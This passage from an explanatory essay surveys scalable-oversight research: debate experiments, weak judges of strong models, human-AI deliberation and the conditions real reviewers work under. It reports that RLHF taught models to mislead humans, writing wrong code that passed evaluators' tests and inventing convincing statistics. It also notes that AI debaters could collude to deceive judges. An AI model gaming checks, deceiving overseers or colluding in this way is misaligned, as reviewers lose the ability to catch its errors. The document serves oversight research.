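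The evidence therefore only weakly favours a reporting channel over an expert director, and the two work better together. Like an engineer at a regulator, an expert director knows which records to ask for and can tell when a reassuring report rests on a bad assumption. But a board that has to start with one should probably start with the channel, and use it to get test results and staff complaints as well as managers' summaries. Boeing could easily have adopted Collins's rule of discussing safety before money, and a director who knew nothing about aircraft could have proposed it.

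## Experiments with people and weaker models judging stronger AI

A director who receives every test result may still misread one. It is hard to measure how often parents, regulators or directors make such mistakes, because their decisions seldom have an agreed right answer. Researchers can measure how often people misjudge AI systems by using questions with known answers.

In the basic scalable oversight experiment, a judge questions a more capable AI system, and the experimenters hide the correct answer from the judge. They put the judge at a disadvantage, perhaps by withholding a text that the system has read, or by choosing a judge who lacks expertise, such as an English teacher for questions about surgery. The system argues for an answer, the judge decides whether to believe it, and the experimenters count the judge's mistakes. They can widen the gap in ability by using a stronger system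 or a weaker judge. Many save money by using a weaker AI model as the judge, which leaves open whether people would judge the same way.

### Why checking can be easier than doing

Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 is slow by hand. If an AI system answers "83 and 97", a person can confirm it with one multiplication, without knowing how the system found them.

Checking an answer this way fails when the answer is that something doesn't exist. If the system said that no two smaller numbers multiply to 8,051, the person would have to try dividing it by 2, 3, 5 and so on, which is the work she wanted to avoid. "This program has no security flaws" and "nothing on this app will harm your child" are also claims that something doesn't exist. A second AI system could help if it were rewarded for proving the first one wrong. It would only have to produce 83 and 97, and the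 person could multiply them to check.

Checking work can also be harder than doing it. A teacher who can solve an equation in a minute may need ten to find the mistake in a pupil's two pages of working. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that AI models often fail to show what is wrong with a subtly faulty program, even when they can write a correct one from scratch.

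### Two AI systems argue and a person decides

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than the truth against an equally capable opponent, much as competing parties bring out the facts in Milgrom and Roberts's model.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this with human judges in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. LLMs are large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The questions were about science-fiction stories, typically around 5,000 words long, that the judges were not allowed to read.

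1. The judge sees a question and two answers, one correct and one wrong but tempting.
2. The experimenters assign one answer to each of two copies of an AI model. Both copies have the story.
3. Each copy writes an argument of up to 150 words and may quote from the story. Software marks a quotation as verified only if it matches the text.
4. Each copy reads the other's argument and responds, until there have been three rounds.
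5. The judge reads the whole exchange, picks an answer and states how confident she is.

Suppose the question is why a captain turned his ship around. One debater quotes him saying the fuel was low. The other quotes an earlier passage in which he notices the fuel gauge is broken. The judge hasn't read the story, but she can see that he may have been lying about the fuel.

Khan and colleagues compared debate to a setup in which a single AI adviser argued for one answer while the judge asked it questions. They had the adviser defend the wrong answer half the time.

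| What the judge had | Human judges right | AI judge right |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and the two answers | 60% | 48% |
| A single AI adviser | 78% | 54% |
| A debate | 88% | 76% |
| The whole story | 89% or more, judging by earlier research | 93% |

With debate, people who had not read the story did almost as well as people who had. They also had a good idea of when they were right. They were at least 75% confident in their answers to about two-thirds of the questions, and 94% of those answers were right. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference.

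In tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters led to more correct verdicts, while a more persuasive single adviser led to fewer. When human judges got a debate wrong, it was usually because the debater with the correct answer had chosen poor quotations. Those who went wrong with a single adviser had usually failed to draw out the passages that would have exposed it.

Khan and colleagues chose these judges from 30 recruits, keeping the 21 who agreed most with one another and explained their decisions best. The judges also lacked only the text, so they could have caught up with the debaters by reading it. Most importantly, they could trust the verified quotations. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without these quotations, a debater defending the wrong answer could have invented a different story.

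### When the judge lacks skill

A judge who lacks expertise, such as knowledge of surgery, has a different problem from one who lacks information, such as the patient's notes. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and science as well as reading, using AI models of varying strength in place of human judges.

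When the judge lacked an article that the debaters had, debate again helped all but the weakest judge, but giving the judge the article worked better. An overseer who can get the original document should probably read it before hiring two experts to debate it.

Most of the benefit disappeared when the judge had the same information as the debaters but less skill. One judge of moderate ability did slightly better with debate than alone, and another showed no clear gain. The weakest judge did worse with debate, as did a judge as capable as the debaters. This is probably because a debate can supply a missing fact in one quotation, but following an argument about a proof takes some of the skill the judge lacks.

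Debate still beat a single adviser on every type of task when the experimenters assigned the adviser's answer at random. Kenton and colleagues considered this a weak standard, because real AI systems don't argue for the wrong answer half the time. So they also looked at cases where the AI defended the answer it would have chosen itself. On the questions that tested skill, its choice was right 84% of the time. A single adviser convinced the judges about equally well whether its choice was right or wrong. When an opponent argued back, the judges caught many more of the wrong choices but also rejected more of the right ones.

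Whether this is a good trade depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose an AI system answers 1,000 questions and gets 950 right. A judge who always agrees with it is right 95% of the time but catches no errors. Another judge catches half of the 50 errors but wrongly rejects a tenth of the correct answers. She stops 25 errors and throws out 95 good answers, so she is right only 88% of the time. Her work is still worthwhile if an error that gets through does more than about four times as much harm as a needless rejection. This is probably true when the answers are drug doses but not when they are film recommendations.

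### Training an AI system to win approval

People's judgements of AI answers also shape later answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's ratings of a model's answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and adjust the first model to earn high predicted ratings. If people approve of answers that merely look right, the training rewards the model for producing such answers.

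Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by asking people to judge answers a model gave before and after such training. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or students, judged answers about passages of several thousand words. They could see the passage but had three minutes, far too little time to read it properly. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests.

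| Task, and what the training rewarded | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after training | All judgements that were mistaken, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, predicted approval of an answer and its argument | 41% → 65% | 43% → 59% |
| Reading, predicted votes of chatbot users | 47% → 70% | 41% → 48% |
| Programming, passing two easy tests | 30% → 48% | 31% → 46% |

People approved more answers after the training, but the answers were hardly more accurate. In the first row, people ended up doing worse than random guessing between the two choices.

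On the programming task, the students in a trial run had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing two simple tests. After training, some wrong programs passed every test the students wrote, although the model had never seen those tests. One of these programs passed only 27% of the full set of tests, compared with 58% for the program the model had written before training. The new programs were also harder to read, so the students relied even more on their tests. On the reading task, the trained model invented statistics that people found convincing.

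The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness doesn't explain the result. Training in itself doesn't explain it either, because when Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for answers that were actually correct, it became more accurate and misled people far less often.

The models were small even by the standards of 2024, and the time limits were tight. Wen and colleagues did not test whether more expert judges would have been harder to mislead. But their experiment shows that training can optimize a system for what an overseer usually checks. If she always checks the same two things, training will tend to produce a system that gets those two things right.

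### People who know what the AI thinks

These 2024 experiments used models that developers have since replaced several times. Newer research focuses more on how people behave when they expect the AI to be right, as most users now do. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that ordinary use resembles the single-adviser setup more than the debate setup, since one person decides whether to accept one model's answer.

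Recchia and colleagues studied this situation in two experiments on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language that hardly anyone speaks. They told participants that the AI was correct most of the time but not always. It was right on three out of four questions.

In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions alone, discussed them with the AI and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by accepting the AI's answers without discussion.

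Half of the participants had first read AI-written arguments for both answers, a very short form of debate. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. They did noticeably better than the others on questions the AI got wrong, although Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison. This result resembles what Kenton and colleagues found with AI judges.

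In 72 cases, someone got the right answer although the AI's original answer was wrong. In 40 of them, the person had caught the AI contradicting itself or had pieced the answer together by asking in different ways. In another 20, the AI had given the right answer this time. Catching contradictions will work less well on an AI that is wrong but consistent.

For the second experiment, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, gave them 48 questions each, and asked them to spend about 20 minutes researching each one online. For half of them, the AI also wrote lists of things to look up. For a Lojban translation, it suggested finding the exact meaning of the two verbs that might mean "cry". The lists didn't improve accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without. Despite up to 16 hours of research each, participants did no better than if they had agreed with the AI every time. Experts thought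 that only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to be useful.

The research also made people more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. Good research should lower average confidence in wrong answers, because some searches will find the mistake, although a search that finds none is a fair reason to trust that particular answer a little more. Recchia and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Participants may have counted support for any detail of the AI's answer as support for its conclusion. Offering some of them a $15 bonus for each correct answer did not prevent this.

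Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing the AI's answers and also averaged 73%. Two of the ten scored higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment, and two scored lower than almost all of those participants. Ten people are too few to prove much, but the result gives some support to other researchers' proposed remedy of showing people the AI's answer only after they have looked at the evidence.

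Recchia and colleagues also explain the more hopeful result of a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with an AI model did better than either could alone. In the data on factual questions, people who kept talking to the model after its first reply were less likely to be right. People may have succeeded by answering what they knew and accepting the model's answer to everything else. This is a sensible way to use AI, but it stops helping once the model knows everything the person does.

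### The newest debates

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) tested debate on people again. The questions concerned ten scientific and technological discoveries and required specialist knowledge. People's accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after a debate, a gain that chance alone would produce about 3% of the time. This result is more encouraging for debate than Kenton and colleagues' results on questions of skill, because these judges lacked expertise.

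The gain is still modest, and people were wrong about two times in five after the debate. The percentages could come from as few as 92 judgements, with 38 correct before the debate and 53 after. A before-and-after comparison can't show that hearing two sides mattered, since people might have learned as much from any text on the subject. The paper also says that the benefit carried over to related topics, where accuracy rose from 51% to 58%, but its own statistical test does not support this claim.

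The AI judges' results were more mixed than the title suggests. In one version of the experiment, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% and seemed to lower Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, though the drop could have been due to chance. A debate that helps one judge may therefore confuse another of similar ability.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is closer to the problem that Wen and colleagues raised. A weaker judge grades a stronger model's answer, either alone or after seeing a critic's argument, and the grade is meant to be used as a training reward. As the title indicates, the critic helps the judge. If it still helps when developers train on the grades, it would be harder for a model to earn approval for an answer that only looks right.

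### What happens as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, 2025) tried to predict how well debate would work with wider gaps in ability than anyone can test. They measured each AI model's general ability by its rating on a website where users vote for the better of two models' answers. The ratings work like those in chess, so a model 400 points ahead should win about ten votes out of 11. The researchers had models debate and judge one another, and fitted lines relating general ability to skill in each role.

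On one set of questions designed to catch common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but, as debaters, were no better at misleading a judge. Judging by these trends, a wide gap in capability is a problem mainly because the judge is weak, so improving the judge should help.

Engels and colleagues used the lines to estimate what would happen if a weak model supervised a slightly stronger one, which then supervised a still stronger one. Supervision has to succeed at every step. If each of three steps succeeds 80% of the time, all three succeed only 51% of the time. Even with the best number of steps, they estimated that debate would succeed 51.7% of the time across a gap of 400 points, and less often across a wider one. A judge guessing between two answers would be right 50% of the time.

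No people took part, and nobody ran the whole chain. Recchia and colleagues also point out that the questions did not get harder as the models improved, so the stronger judges may have already known the answers without needing the debate. In that case, even the encouraging finding about better judges might not apply to questions that no available judge can answer.

### What a judge needs besides knowledge

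The judges in these experiments only had to choose an answer. The experimenters gave them permission to decide, at least a few minutes per question, and usually a reason to try. Gaube and colleagues treat all three as conditions for intervening, but real overseers often lack them.

Suppose a council employee reviews housing benefit decisions that an AI system has drafted. She has 200 to review each day, which leaves a little over two minutes for each. One refusal looks wrong to her.

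- **Authority.** She may not have permission to open the applicant's file or overrule the draft.
- **Time.** Reading the file would take 20 minutes, and she would fall nine cases behind.
- **Willingness.** Her manager counts closed cases, and nobody will blame her for a mistake that the system made.
- **A feasible intervention.** Rejecting a draft may require a three-page form, or the payment may already have stopped.

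Gaube and colleagues warn that targets rewarding quick acceptance work against careful review, and that an overseer with responsibility but no real power can be blamed for a failure she couldn't have prevented. Training her to understand AI would solve neither problem. When they applied their framework to a hiring system with two official overseers, they found a risk that each would leave the job to the other. Aghion and Tirole's model predicts the same when several superiors share the checking.

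Gaube and colleagues also recommend that someone other than the employee reading individual drafts look for patterns over weeks or months, such as the system refusing one group of applicants too often, and have the system retrained. A compliance officer should be able to suspend it. An employee who notices one odd refusal can't tell from that case alone that the same thing has happened to 300 people.

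An organisation may have all of this and still not use it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which is about AI systems that help develop other AI systems, distinguishes the capacity to oversee from the oversight that takes place. A company might employ enough experts but skip the review because it costs too much or delays a product.

Gaube and colleagues point out that people who rely on an AI system get less practice at the task, and so may lose the skill they need to notice its mistakes. For example, a council employee may lose the ability to write drafts after five years of approving them.

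### An AI system and a child

Some methods that help in judging AI would be impossible or wrong to use with a child. A developer can repeat a test many times because each new copy of a model starts with no record of earlier tests. A mother who sent fake strangers to message her daughter would learn something the first time, but her daughter would remember it and might stop telling her about real strangers.

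A developer can also make a model argue against itself by assigning opposite answers to two copies. A parent can ask a 14-year-old for the best case against an app she wants, but she will probably not try very hard, because she still wants the app. Two copies of a model may share a false belief, in which case neither will correct the other. Engels and colleagues also warn that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge, like two brothers who agree on a story before their parents question them.

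Children have a right to some privacy, so a parent shouldn't read everything just to be better informed. They also need practice making decisions before they grow up, so a father who made every decision about his son's phone correctly until the boy was 18 would still have done badly in that respect. The experiments have no equivalent of this need for practice, because they measure only whether the judge was right.

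A platform company is more like the AI system than the child is. Outsiders can open as many test accounts as they need without hurting anyone's trust, and they can ask for evidence they can check, like the verified quotations in Khan and colleagues' experiment. Wen and colleagues' experiment suggests that these testers, and the regulators who can now test AI models themselves, should vary their tests and keep some of them secret. Otherwise, companies may build products that pass the published tests but few others.
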